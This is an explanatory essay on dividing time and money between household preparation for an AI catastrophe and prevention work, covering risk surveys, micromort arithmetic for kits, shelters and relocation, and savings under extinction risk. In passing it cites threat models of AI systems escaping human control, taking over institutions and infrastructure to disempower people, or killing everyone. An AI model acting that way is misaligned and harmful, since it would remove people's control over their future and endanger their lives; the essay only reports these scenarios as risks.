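# Preparing for an AI catastrophe or helping to prevent one: how an individual should divide time and money

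## The choice and the probabilities behind it

Some researchers, executives and forecasters think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. They worry about systems that escape human control, AI-designed biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A person who takes this seriously can divide their limited time and money among three uses. The first is *personal preparation*, such as storing food and water, which reduces the harm to their household if a catastrophe happens. The second is *prevention*, which is work, donations or political action that aims to make a catastrophe less likely for everyone. Prevention includes safety research, governance and *advocacy*, which works through public opinion, lawmakers and companies. The third is everything else they value, such as family, a career or another cause. Preparation and prevention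 are worthwhile only if they are worth more than what the person would otherwise do with the same time and money.

This choice depends heavily on the kind of disaster. *Extinction* here means the death of every human being. A *survivable catastrophe* kills or harms very many people but leaves survivors. Stored food would be useless in an extinction but might help a good deal in a survivable catastrophe, while prevention can be valuable against both.

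### Expected value

The usual way to compare uncertain options is by *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a train traveller can buy a fixed ticket or pay $15 more for a flexible one. With the fixed ticket, missing the train means buying a new ticket for $60. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the chance of missing the train is 10%, the expected extra cost of the fixed ticket is 0.10 × $60 + 0.90 × $0 = $6, so the flexible ticket isn't worth the extra $15. If the chance is 40%, the expected extra cost is $24 and the flexible ticket is the better choice. At 25%, the two options have the same expected cost.

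A traveller can plan without knowing whether they will miss the train, as long as they have a decent guess at how likely that is and how bad it would be. Decisions about AI risk are similar, but the guesses are far worse and the person could lose their life.

### Three probabilities that people run together

"There's a 10% chance that AI kills us all, so I should do something" sounds like one claim about probability, and it hides three:

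- the probability that a catastrophe happens;
- the probability that one's preparations save one's life if it does;
- the probability that one's own contribution prevents it.

Nearly every published estimate is of the probability that a catastrophe happens. The other two probabilities, that preparing saves a person's life and that their help prevents a catastrophe, concern *counterfactual effects*, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened anyway. Stored water did not save someone who would have survived without it, and a donation that only replaces another donor's money does not help prevent a catastrophe.

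Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a catastrophe is 10%, with 2 percentage points from extinction and 8 from survivable catastrophe. Suppose also that preparing raises a person's chance of living through a survivable catastrophe by one percentage point. The probability that preparing saves that person's life is then 0.08 × 0.01, or 8 in 10,000. If extinction instead accounts for 8 points and survivable catastrophe for 2, that probability falls to 2 in 10,000, although the total probability of catastrophe is still 10%.

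Now suppose that a year of donations lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a hundred million (again an invented figure), from 10% to 9.999999%. This reduction is already a change in the probability of catastrophe, so multiplying it by 10% would count the risk twice. A more optimistic estimate of one in ten million would leave the risk at 9.99999%. On any of these inputs, the chance of personally preventing the disaster is thousands of times smaller than the chance that preparation saves one's own life. But preventing the disaster would save everyone, so comparing the probabilities isn't enough to decide between the two.

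*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources), describes the narrow range of outcomes in which preparation is worthwhile. Preparing can't help a household if everyone dies, and it has little point if life mostly continues as normal. It is useful only in futures where things go badly wrong but an individual's preparations can still help. A high overall estimate of AI risk is therefore a weak reason to stockpile supplies unless a good part of that risk lies in those futures.

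### What the estimates measure

A disaster that destroyed governments and power grids would not automatically kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are scattered across the globe and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI-driven process that wrecked global institutions would need some additional mechanism to eliminate the survivors. Extinction could also happen without a prior collapse. Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, is a separate outcome, but the most quoted surveys combine it with extinction in the same question.

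The best-known estimates for extinction alone come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which ended before the release of ChatGPT. Its participants included 89 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and 80 domain experts. The median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance, and the median domain expert gave it 3%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

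The same participants also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for domain experts. Subtracting the extinction medians from these figures is rough, but it suggests that both groups placed at least three quarters of their catastrophe risk in outcomes that leave survivors. That is relevant to a household deciding whether to prepare, even if the survivors could be few and miserable.

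AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks a broader question. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the next survey, sent out in December 2024 but not published until September 2026, the median doubled to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

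The doubling deserves some caution. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. People who worry about the subject may also be more likely to reply. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can give a terrible outcome a 10% chance and still be more concerned about something else.

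The newest panel estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about several levels of harm. The report gives no figure for extinction. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the median expert estimate depended heavily on how fast AI advances. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the estimate was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, it was 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates.

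Giving those two scenarios equal weight, and ignoring everything in between, produces a probability of 6% by 2100. Putting 90% on the rapid one raises it to 9.2%. Even the rapid-progress figure is a little below the unconditional 12% that the tournament's domain experts gave in 2022. So the panel's forecasts don't suggest that experts think mass death is more likely than they did four years ago, whereas the AI Impacts series does. Both comparisons are weak evidence because the experts were different people each time.

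Smaller disasters look much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031, which implies a roughly 16% overall chance of one by then.

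That is hard to reconcile with *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts rate a question over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. They aren't independent, and the list includes slow-moving harms, such as inequality and unemployment, that aren't single events. Still, the gap suggests that the answer depends heavily on the format of the question. Financial losses alone can also meet both thresholds. In the Delphi study, either a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and stored water doesn't protect anyone from a financial loss.

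Individual estimates of the probability of AI "doom" range from near zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of under 0.01% from Yann LeCun and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of modern AI, and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It adds that people use "doom" to mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

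New estimates of the risk appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's bullet-point summary has "this decade" instead, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% for extinction with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

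These people know the technology well, but their estimates are also the ones that get widely repeated. Who is included can by itself shift an average a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before anyone had spoken at a public Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's average answer to a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 50.5%.

For someone planning a year's budget, a forecast's time limit matters as much as its definitions. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and 10% by 2100 is about 0.14% a year. The AI Impacts wording has no date, so converting its 10% to a yearly figure requires an assumption about timing.

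A cautious reader could use estimates of roughly 0.4% to 10% for extinction this century and 2% to 12% for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The second category includes extinction, so a person's estimate for extinction can't be higher than their estimate for the wider category. The insiders' estimates for extinction are well above 10%, and there is no track record on events of this kind that could rule them out.

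### What worried people do

The best-known examples of personal preparation come from very rich people. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told his team that the company would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally at least as capable as people). *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) takes this from excerpts of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in The Atlantic. He reportedly expected governments everywhere to want the technology, so the bunker was meant to protect his colleagues from other people at least as much as from the AI. He was also an AI safety researcher at the time, so he was pursuing preparation and prevention together.

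Harrison Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, describes the stockpile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land he can fly to. Altman gave that list in 2016, and most of it would be as useful in a nuclear war or a pandemic as in an AI catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has a roughly 5,000-square-foot underground space in Hawaii, which he calls a "little shelter". These preparations are weak evidence about what an ordinary household should buy. The cost of a shelter is trivial for a billionaire, so even a very small chance of needing it could justify the expense.

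Others have changed their work instead. Forlini (2026) notes in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. She complains that he left the public with no idea what to do, since his main appeal was to other researchers at the labs.

People with similar fears also reach opposite decisions about where to work. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site Smartmania, covers video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former AI lab employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and stays because he believes his work directly lowers it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts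 and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample, so these cases don't show how common each choice is.

### Private and public goods

Personal preparation is mostly a *private good*: the household that pays for food, water and medicine uses them and can keep others from doing so. Prevention is a *public good*, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. If safety research or a new law stops a catastrophe, it protects people who gave nothing or opposed the law as well as those who donated. Each person can therefore leave others to pay, and someone who considers only their own household has little reason to contribute, even when everyone would be better off if all did. Preparation can also help others, since a prepared household may share its supplies and makes fewer demands on rescuers. But the household still gets most of the benefit, whereas nearly all the benefit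 of a donation to prevention goes to strangers.

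## Estimating what household preparation is worth

A household can start by sorting possible disasters according to whether its preparations would change what happens to it.

| Scenario | What an ordinary household's preparations could do |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Almost nothing |
| Engineered pandemic | Lower the chance of infection, with respirators and enough food to stay at home |
| Attack on infrastructure | Replace water, food, heat and medicine until services return |
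| Unrest or war | Make it easier to stay indoors or to leave, depending heavily on where people live |
| No disaster | Nothing, except in ordinary storms and power cuts |

In *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* (July 2026), Ben Norman calls the survivable cases "messy middle" scenarios and thinks pandemics and cyberattacks are the most worth preparing for. He would buy a reusable respirator, keep one or two weeks of food, water and medicine, and improve the household's cybersecurity. People with plenty of space and money might store enough for a month or two, though he thinks the extra benefit is less clear. He would limit preparation to "perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds" and then go back to helping prevent the disaster.

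A forum post, *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it*, argues for much more preparation. Its author thinks advanced AI is more likely to cause war, civil unrest or a breakdown of supply chains than to kill everyone. An AI that tried to disempower people wouldn't need to kill most of them, since it could destroy or take over their institutions and infrastructure. The author therefore wants to learn to live without electricity or shops, partly to survive and partly as a signal to others.

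One commenter replied that AI will probably turn out to be either not that dangerous or lethal no matter what people do. If it develops slowly and causes civilisation to collapse without killing everyone, the commenter argued, there should be plenty of time to prepare later. The commenter sees no significant chance of a collapse that comes with little warning and in which preparing now would help.

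The author's premise is reasonable. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both superforecasters and experts assigned most of the probability of catastrophe to outcomes that leave survivors. But the commenter's reply is a strong argument against learning survival skills now, which is only worthwhile if a long collapse could arrive faster than people can learn them. The reply is a much weaker argument against buying cheap supplies. Norman expects respirators to sell out quickly in a severe pandemic, and an attack on infrastructure may come with no warning.

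Small attacks of this kind happened in October 2026. Hackers took control of internet-connected refrigeration in dozens of supermarkets across seven EU countries and switched on the defrost mode, spoiling several tonnes of food, according to Antena 3's *Pregătiri de urgență în UE*, citing Euronews. A similar attack had hit about 700 French supermarkets earlier that month. Whether or not AI played any part, a cupboard of tinned food is a good response to this sort of disruption and requires no farming skills.

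### The formula

To put a value on preparation, take each scenario's probability and multiply it by the amount that preparation lowers one's chance of dying in it. Then add up the results, convert the total into money and subtract the cost:

net value = V × (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …) − C

Here p is the probability of a scenario, r is the risk of death without preparation minus the risk with it, V is the value of a statistical life and C is the cost. The scenarios mustn't overlap, or the sum will count the same death twice. The probabilities also have to cover the period the supplies will last, so a ten-year forecast doesn't suit food that expires in two years unless C includes replacing it.

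The *value of a statistical life* comes from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If a million people each pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they spend $10 million and expect to avert one death. That puts the value at $10 million, though it doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for that amount.

A *micromort* is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so at $10 million per life, avoiding one is worth $10. By one common estimate, driving about 370 km carries that risk. The $10 million figure is rounded and a little out of date. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $10.5 million for 2018 and $9.1 million for 2012. At the current figure, avoiding a micromort is worth $14.20. These are averages for public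 policy, and someone with little money to spare could sensibly use a much lower number for their own spending.

The formula covers one person, so a household adds up the results for its members. It also counts only deaths, so it assigns almost no value to Norman's cybersecurity advice, which includes unique passwords, two-factor authentication, backups and an agreed way for relatives to confirm urgent requests for money. Yet these measures may well be the best value on his list. For illustration, if a household has a 5% chance of losing $5,000 to AI-assisted fraud and better habits halve that chance, the expected saving is $125 for a few hours' work.

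### A $300 kit

Suppose that one person buys a $300 kit with a respirator, spare filters and some stored food. All the inputs here are illustrative:

- there is a 2% chance of a severe pandemic while the kit is usable;
- an unprepared person has a 1% chance of dying in that pandemic;
- the kit cuts that risk by a quarter.

The kit reduces the risk of death by 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.00005, or 50 micromorts. At $10 per micromort, that reduction is worth $500, which is $200 more than the kit costs. At the Department of Transportation's current figure, it is worth $710, which is $410 more than the kit costs.

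All three inputs are uncertain by more than a factor of two, and some plausible changes to them reverse the answer. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Reduction in micromorts | Value at $10 each | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $500 | $200 |
| Chance of pandemic 0.5% | 12.5 | $125 | −$175 |
| Chance of pandemic 5% | 125 | $1,250 | $950 |
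| Unprepared death risk 0.2% | 10 | $100 | −$200 |
| Unprepared death risk 5% | 250 | $2,500 | $2,200 |
| Kit cuts risk by 5% | 10 | $100 | −$200 |
| Kit cuts risk by half | 100 | $1,000 | $700 |

The kit is worth $5 if all three inputs are at their low values and $12,500 if all three are at their high values. It pays for itself if it removes at least 30 micromorts. If the other two inputs stay at their original values, reaching that threshold takes at least a 1.2% chance of a pandemic, a 0.6% death risk or a 15% cut in that risk. These thresholds are more useful than the $500 estimate because a person can judge whether a kit would cut their risk by at least 15% without settling on an exact figure.

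Expert estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. These estimates allow a rough check of the kit's value in a much worse pandemic. Suppose a third of that risk comes from survivable pandemics, an unprepared person has a 10% chance of dying in one, and the kit again cuts that chance by a quarter. The kit then removes about 7 micromorts in the slow case and 83 in the rapid one. On these numbers, whether AI risk alone justifies the purchase depends on how fast someone expects AI to advance.

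AI risk doesn't have to justify the purchase alone, though. A respirator works equally well whether a virus came from an AI-assisted laboratory or a bat, so the right probability is the chance of a severe pandemic from any cause. The same supplies can help in other scenarios too. If there's a 5% chance of a long failure of infrastructure, an unprepared person has a 0.05% chance of dying in it and stored supplies halve that risk, the kit removes another 12.5 micromorts, worth $125. (These inputs are also illustrative.)

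The larger omission is time. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, just under seven hours spent buying the kit and learning to use it would cancel a surplus of $200. At that rate, Norman's full week of 40 hours is worth $1,200. Supplies add $400, so to justify the $1,600 total, his programme would need to remove 160 micromorts from one person's risk or provide much of its value in other ways, such as preventing fraud or protecting the rest of the household. His limit is therefore more generous than it sounds, and a household that can do most of the programme in a weekend gets much more value for its time and money.

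### What a respirator can achieve

The example assumed that the kit cuts the risk of death by a quarter. The respirator accounts for most of that reduction, and its effect depends on the filter, the fit and how consistently people wear it.

Norman passes on a recommendation for a 3M 6200-series mask with P100 filters, which costs roughly £20–£40. It's a rubber half-mask that covers the nose and mouth. A P100 filter stops at least 99.97% of particles in laboratory tests, but air that leaks around the edge of the mask isn't filtered. Norman therefore advises people to shave, learn to check the seal and buy the right size for each member of the household.

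A respirator's *protection factor* is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside it. A factor of 10 means the wearer breathes in a tenth of what they otherwise would. US workplace rules assign half-masks a factor of 10, far below what the filter alone would suggest. That figure applies to wearers who have had training and a fit test, and someone who has had neither could get less protection.

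A well-fitted mask doesn't protect someone who takes it off at home and catches the disease from a relative. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 42.7% of people living with someone who had the omicron variant caught it from them, compared with 29.7% for delta, according to Science News' *Here's what to do when someone at home has COVID-19*.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two people live together, and each has a 30% chance of catching a disease outside the home without a mask. Assume infection risk is proportional to exposure, a mask has a protection factor of 10, and the omicron rate applies at home. Of these figures, only the omicron rate measures the spread of an actual disease.

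| Who wears a mask outside | First person's chance of infection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39% | – |
| Only the first person, half the time | 27% | 30% |
| Only the first person, always | 15% | 60% |
| Both, always | 4% | 89% |

The quarter in the $300 example is therefore about what one person could expect from wearing a decent mask around half the time while their partner wears none. A second mask is a better investment than it would appear from the first person's calculation, because each mask protects both of them. A more infectious disease, or one that spreads by touch or through water, would change all these figures.

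Households can also reduce transmission at home. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, recommends isolating a sick person in a room kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the house, so that air flows in rather than out. A cheap window fan that blows outside air into the other rooms helps maintain the pressure difference and dilutes any contaminated air that escapes. This costs far less than hospital-grade ventilation, and a household can set it up after a pandemic starts if it already owns a fan.

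### Food, water and official advice

Governments have long recommended household supplies, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2025 the European Commission urged member states to ensure that citizens had an emergency kit for at least 72 hours (Euronews, 2025). On 3 November 2026 it issued guidelines for national and local authorities. According to Fakti.bg's *Citizens Should Be Prepared to Cope for 72 Hours in a Crisis*, the guidelines aren't binding and don't set a single list of items, so countries can adapt them to their own risks. Star.gr's *Κιτ Επιβίωσης 72 Ωρών* lists about two litres of water per person per day, and high-protection masks among the items to pack for an evacuation.

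Sweden asks for more. MCF's *Basics of home preparedness*, the current advice from the country's civil-defence agency, tells people to plan for at least a week without outside help. Its checklist includes:

- a radio that works without mains power;
- water, and food that needs no refrigeration;
- a stove, blankets and another source of heat;
- essential medicines;
- cash, in case card payments fail;
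- important phone numbers on paper.

*Home preparedness*, from Boden Municipality in northern Sweden, recommends at least three litres of water per person per day. A family of four would store 84 litres for a week at that rate, compared with 24 litres for three days under the EU allowance. Either amount is cheap to store.

The two periods reflect different assumptions about how long help takes to arrive. The EU's 72 hours is the time authorities need to mobilise assistance. MCF can't say exactly what will happen after a week, but it expects society to have gathered its resources by then. This advice is sensible and a good reason to own a week's supplies, but it isn't evidence of how much a week of food lowers anyone's risk of death, so a household still has to guess r for stored food.

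The guess should be larger for some people, such as those who depend on daily medication. They could die in a two-week disruption that would only be unpleasant for a healthy neighbour, so an extra month of that medicine could be worth more to them than all their other supplies. MCF notes that people in Sweden can often collect a month's supply of a prescription at a time.

### What bigger measures have to deliver

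Since the risk reductions are so uncertain, it's easier to start with each measure's cost and work out how many micromorts it must remove to justify that cost. The costs in this table are for one person. The shelter cost is a rounded estimate from a design described below, and the others are illustrative.

| Measure | Cost | Micromorts needed at $10 million per life | At $14.2 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
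| Basic kit | $300 | 30 | 21 |
| Three months of supplies | $2,000 | 200 | 141 |
| Home bioshelter | $10,000 | 1,000 | 704 |
| A year's relocation | $30,000 | 3,000 | 2,113 |
| Private bunker | $200,000 | 20,000 | 14,085 |

The value of each measure depends on what it adds to the next cheaper one. For someone who already owns the basic kit, three months of supplies cost another $1,700, so they must remove at least 170 micromorts beyond those the kit removes. Most emergencies end within days, so the extra food only matters in a long collapse. Suppose there's a 1% chance of such a collapse arriving without warning, an unprepared person has a 20% chance of dying in it, and the supplies cut that risk by a tenth. The supplies then remove 200 micromorts and are just worth buying. If the chance of such a collapse is 0.1%, they remove only 20 and aren't close to being worth buying. The disagreement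 between the aspiring survivalist and the commenter therefore depends almost entirely on how likely a sudden, long collapse is.

The bioshelter would protect against an extreme biological disaster, such as one caused by *mirror bacteria*. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Scientists worry that they could spread unchecked because natural predators might not be able to consume them. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10 000* describes a plastic tent inside a garage or other building. Fans push air into it through several filters in a row, and the higher pressure inside keeps unfiltered air from leaking in.

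The designer aims for at most a 1% chance that a single living microbe reaches the occupants' air in a year, cautiously assuming that one could kill them all. Four people would need up to 100,000 cubic metres of air in that time. At 10 million microbes per cubic metre, the level in the worst dust storms, about 10¹² microbes would reach the filters. To meet the target, the filters would have to let through fewer than one in 10¹⁴.

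In tests at the Los Alamos laboratory, filters in series let through one particle in 10¹² on average and one in 10¹⁰ at worst. At those rates, about one microbe a year would get into the shelter in the average case and about 100 in the worst case. The designer is fairly confident that filters can reach the target, but it requires them to perform 100 times better than the average test result.

The materials cost $46,400 for six people, or $7,733 each, excluding labour, design and company overheads. At $10 million per life, the shelter would have to reduce each person's risk of death by about 773 micromorts to justify that cost. If it would cut an occupant's risk of death in a mirror-life disaster from 90% to 40% (a generous guess), the materials are worth buying if the probability of the disaster is at least about 0.15%. Someone very worried about engineered organisms could plausibly put it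 that high. But the occupants would also need food and power for months or years, and somewhere to go afterwards. The designer warns that the account of the threat could be wrong in parts and has started a company that may sell the shelters, which is another reason to treat the cost and performance figures cautiously.

If enough people had shelters, some might survive a biological disaster that would otherwise cause human extinction, as long as the threat didn't pursue them inside. Norman thinks even the most luxurious bunker would fail against a misaligned AI that was killing everyone.

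A private bunker can cost more than it would be worth to one person, even if it protected them perfectly. Suppose someone has an 8% chance of experiencing a survivable catastrophe and a 20% chance of dying if it happens. Their total risk from such catastrophes is 1.6%, or 16,000 micromorts. At $10 per micromort, a $200,000 bunker would have to remove 20,000 micromorts to be worth its price, which is more than their entire risk. If a family of four shared the bunker, it would have to remove only 5,000 micromorts per person, but that is still almost a third of each person's risk, and they would have to reach the bunker in time.

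### Whether to leave London in 2022

Relocation is the one expensive measure for which forecasters have worked through a real decision in detail. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022), a group with a strong forecasting record, asked whether people should leave London and other major cities because of the risk of nuclear war. Eight forecasters took part, including three from outside the group. They estimated four probabilities for the following month:

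- a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO that killed at least one person: 0.067%;
- a nuclear strike on London, given such an exchange: 18%;
- an informed person failing to get out beforehand: 25%;
- that person dying in the strike: 78%.

Multiplying these gives about 24 micromorts. After dropping the highest and lowest forecasts, the range was 7 to 61. For someone with 50 years left, 24 micromorts is an expected loss of about 10 hours of life. Samotsvety judged that the lost work and hassle of moving out would outweigh that, and didn't recommend it. At $10 per micromort, avoiding the risk was worth $240, while a month away from home could easily cost $3,000 in rent and disrupted work.

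J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear-policy expert at the think tank New America, followed the same steps and got 0.037%, or 370 micromorts. At that risk, leaving for the month was worth $3,700, more than the $3,000 cost. So two careful estimates of the same risk, made within weeks of each other, supported opposite decisions.

Most of the gap came from two of the four steps. Scoblic put the chance of a strike on London after a nuclear exchange at 65%, because he doubted that governments could control escalation once anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The forecasters had put it at 18%, which he considered a confident answer to a question that strategists have argued over since the start of the Cold War. He also put the chance of failing to escape at 70%, since many other Londoners would be trying to leave at the same time. The forecasters replied that their readers would leave earlier than he assumed,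 which explained nearly a threefold difference. They also thought his baseline for nuclear war was too high, and he accepted that correcting it should lower his estimate somewhat. He agreed that people who followed clear rules for leaving would be more likely to escape, but questioned how many would follow them.

No nuclear weapon hit London, but this barely helps to decide who was right, because a strike was very unlikely on either forecast. The chance of one that month was about 0.012% on Samotsvety's numbers and about 0.07% on Scoblic's. Forecasts of AI disasters are hard to check for the same reason, and there is even less history to base them on.

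Scoblic also objected to measuring nuclear war in micromorts or lost hours. He thought these units made it sound as minor as the time lost to a short daily nap, and that counting deaths missed what the loss of a city would do to a society. The second point weakens the case for protecting oneself, because a person who escaped would live in a wrecked country, and the years they saved might be fewer and worse than the 50 in the calculation. The same damage to society makes preventing the war more valuable, but it isn't included in a household's micromorts.

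In an update that October, Samotsvety (2022) estimated that staying in London for the next one to three months would shorten readers' lives by an expected 2 to 300 hours (nearly two weeks). Its seven forecasters put the chance of a nuclear strike on London that month at between one in a hundred million and one in a hundred. The group still guessed that most people would lose more by leaving than by staying, but it recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, which it thought would raise the risk about tenfold.

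That rule is more useful than the estimate behind it. It lets a household avoid paying for relocation while the risk is low, as long as the household decides in advance where it would go and what would make it leave. The rule works if the warning comes early enough and people act on it, which is what the forecasters and Scoblic disagreed about. An AI-enabled pandemic might give some warning, so a household could plan to leave a crowded city or stop going to work when unusual cases are reported abroad. An attack on the power grid might come without warning, so the household would need to have stored water beforehand.

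## Savings, investments and career plans under AI risk

A pension takes decades to build, whereas stored water only has to last a few weeks. The pension's value therefore depends on whether its owner lives to draw it and on what money will buy by then.

### How a chance of extinction discounts savings

Retirement savings are useless if everyone dies before retirement. Suppose that in each year humanity is still alive, the chance of extinction is h (the *hazard rate*). The chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, and the expected value of money saved for t years from now is multiplied by the same factor. Over 30 years, a hazard rate of 1% reduces the expected value of $10,000 to about $7,400, and a rate of 5% reduces it to about $2,100.

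Interest counteracts the hazard. If savings earn 4% a year after inflation (an illustrative figure), a 1% annual hazard lowers the effective return to about 3%. A 5% hazard makes it slightly negative, so someone who cared only about expected dollars would save nothing.

But an extra dollar matters far more to a person with almost no money. Suppose someone divides their money between today and a retirement 30 years away, and a doubling of their spending is worth the same to them whatever level they start from. If s is the chance of reaching retirement, they should choose the split that maximises

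log(spending now) + s × log(spending in retirement)

The best share to save is s/(1 + s), whatever the interest rate.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 30 years | Best share to save |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 74% | 43% |
| 5% | 21% | 18% |

Even with a 79% chance of extinction before retirement, this person saves about a third of what they would save with no risk, because they have a one-in-five chance of reaching retirement and would be miserable then without savings.

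This argument still applies to people who expect a state pension, but it is weaker. The average retired US worker receives about $24,900 a year from Social Security, according to Money Talks News' *Elon Musk Says Saving for the Distant Future Is ‘Pointless.’* The programme's trustees expect its retirement fund to run out in late 2032, after which its income would cover 78% of benefits, or about $19,400 at today's average.

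Extinction also differs from an individual's death because a person who dies can leave their savings to someone. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) work out how this affects discounting. If M is the yearly risk of extinction and m is the yearly risk of dying from anything else, a purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's spending by (1 − M)(1 − m), so both risks count equally. In a population of constant size, someone who cares about their whole family line multiplies it by 1 − M instead. If both risks are 1%, the selfish person discounts the future by about 2% a year and the family-minded person by 1%.

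Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely become more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it. They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. Donors to AI safety mostly hope to fund such measures, so the finding is a weaker argument against donating than it first seems. The added impatience matters most for slow projects, since a 5% annual risk of extinction takes only 5% off the expected value of a benefit that arrives next year, but more off later ones. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether worried people save or donate less.

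### Spend now or save more

John-Clark Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) argues for spending sooner. Levin thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more than 50% likely before 2030 and more than 80% likely before 2037. If it goes well, he argues, people will be so much richer that an extra dollar will hardly matter, and if it goes badly, they could be dead. Either way, he thinks a family that wants to visit Italy should go now. He expects that people in their thirties or younger will usually get more from a dollar spent today than from one spent after 2050, though he advises against maxing out credit cards.

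Elon Musk goes further, writing on 29 October 2026 that saving for the distant future is "pointless" because superintelligent AI will bring abundance. Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at Wharton, has objected that greater wealth doesn't guarantee everyone a share of it, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

Levin's argument has the same gap. One commenter on his post recommended building up capital before human labour loses its value. The commenter argued that cheaper goods would make savings go further, though land and rent might stay expensive. Public support could also be limited in countries with no large AI companies to tax. Another reply was that most readers don't have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives. That is probably true, but savings to cover three years of expenses would still help someone a great deal if their wages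 disappeared.

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also advises people to save more, in the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*. His other suggestions include building a network of well-informed contacts and learning skills either close to AI or far from it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recommends a mostly normal life, including most of the usual retirement saving. A normal future could still happen, and knowing that one is unprepared for it is stressful. Assets are also useful in abnormal futures, including ones that suddenly offer a chance to influence events. He would have a few important experiences sooner, but thinks that living as if there were no tomorrow stops being fun within months.

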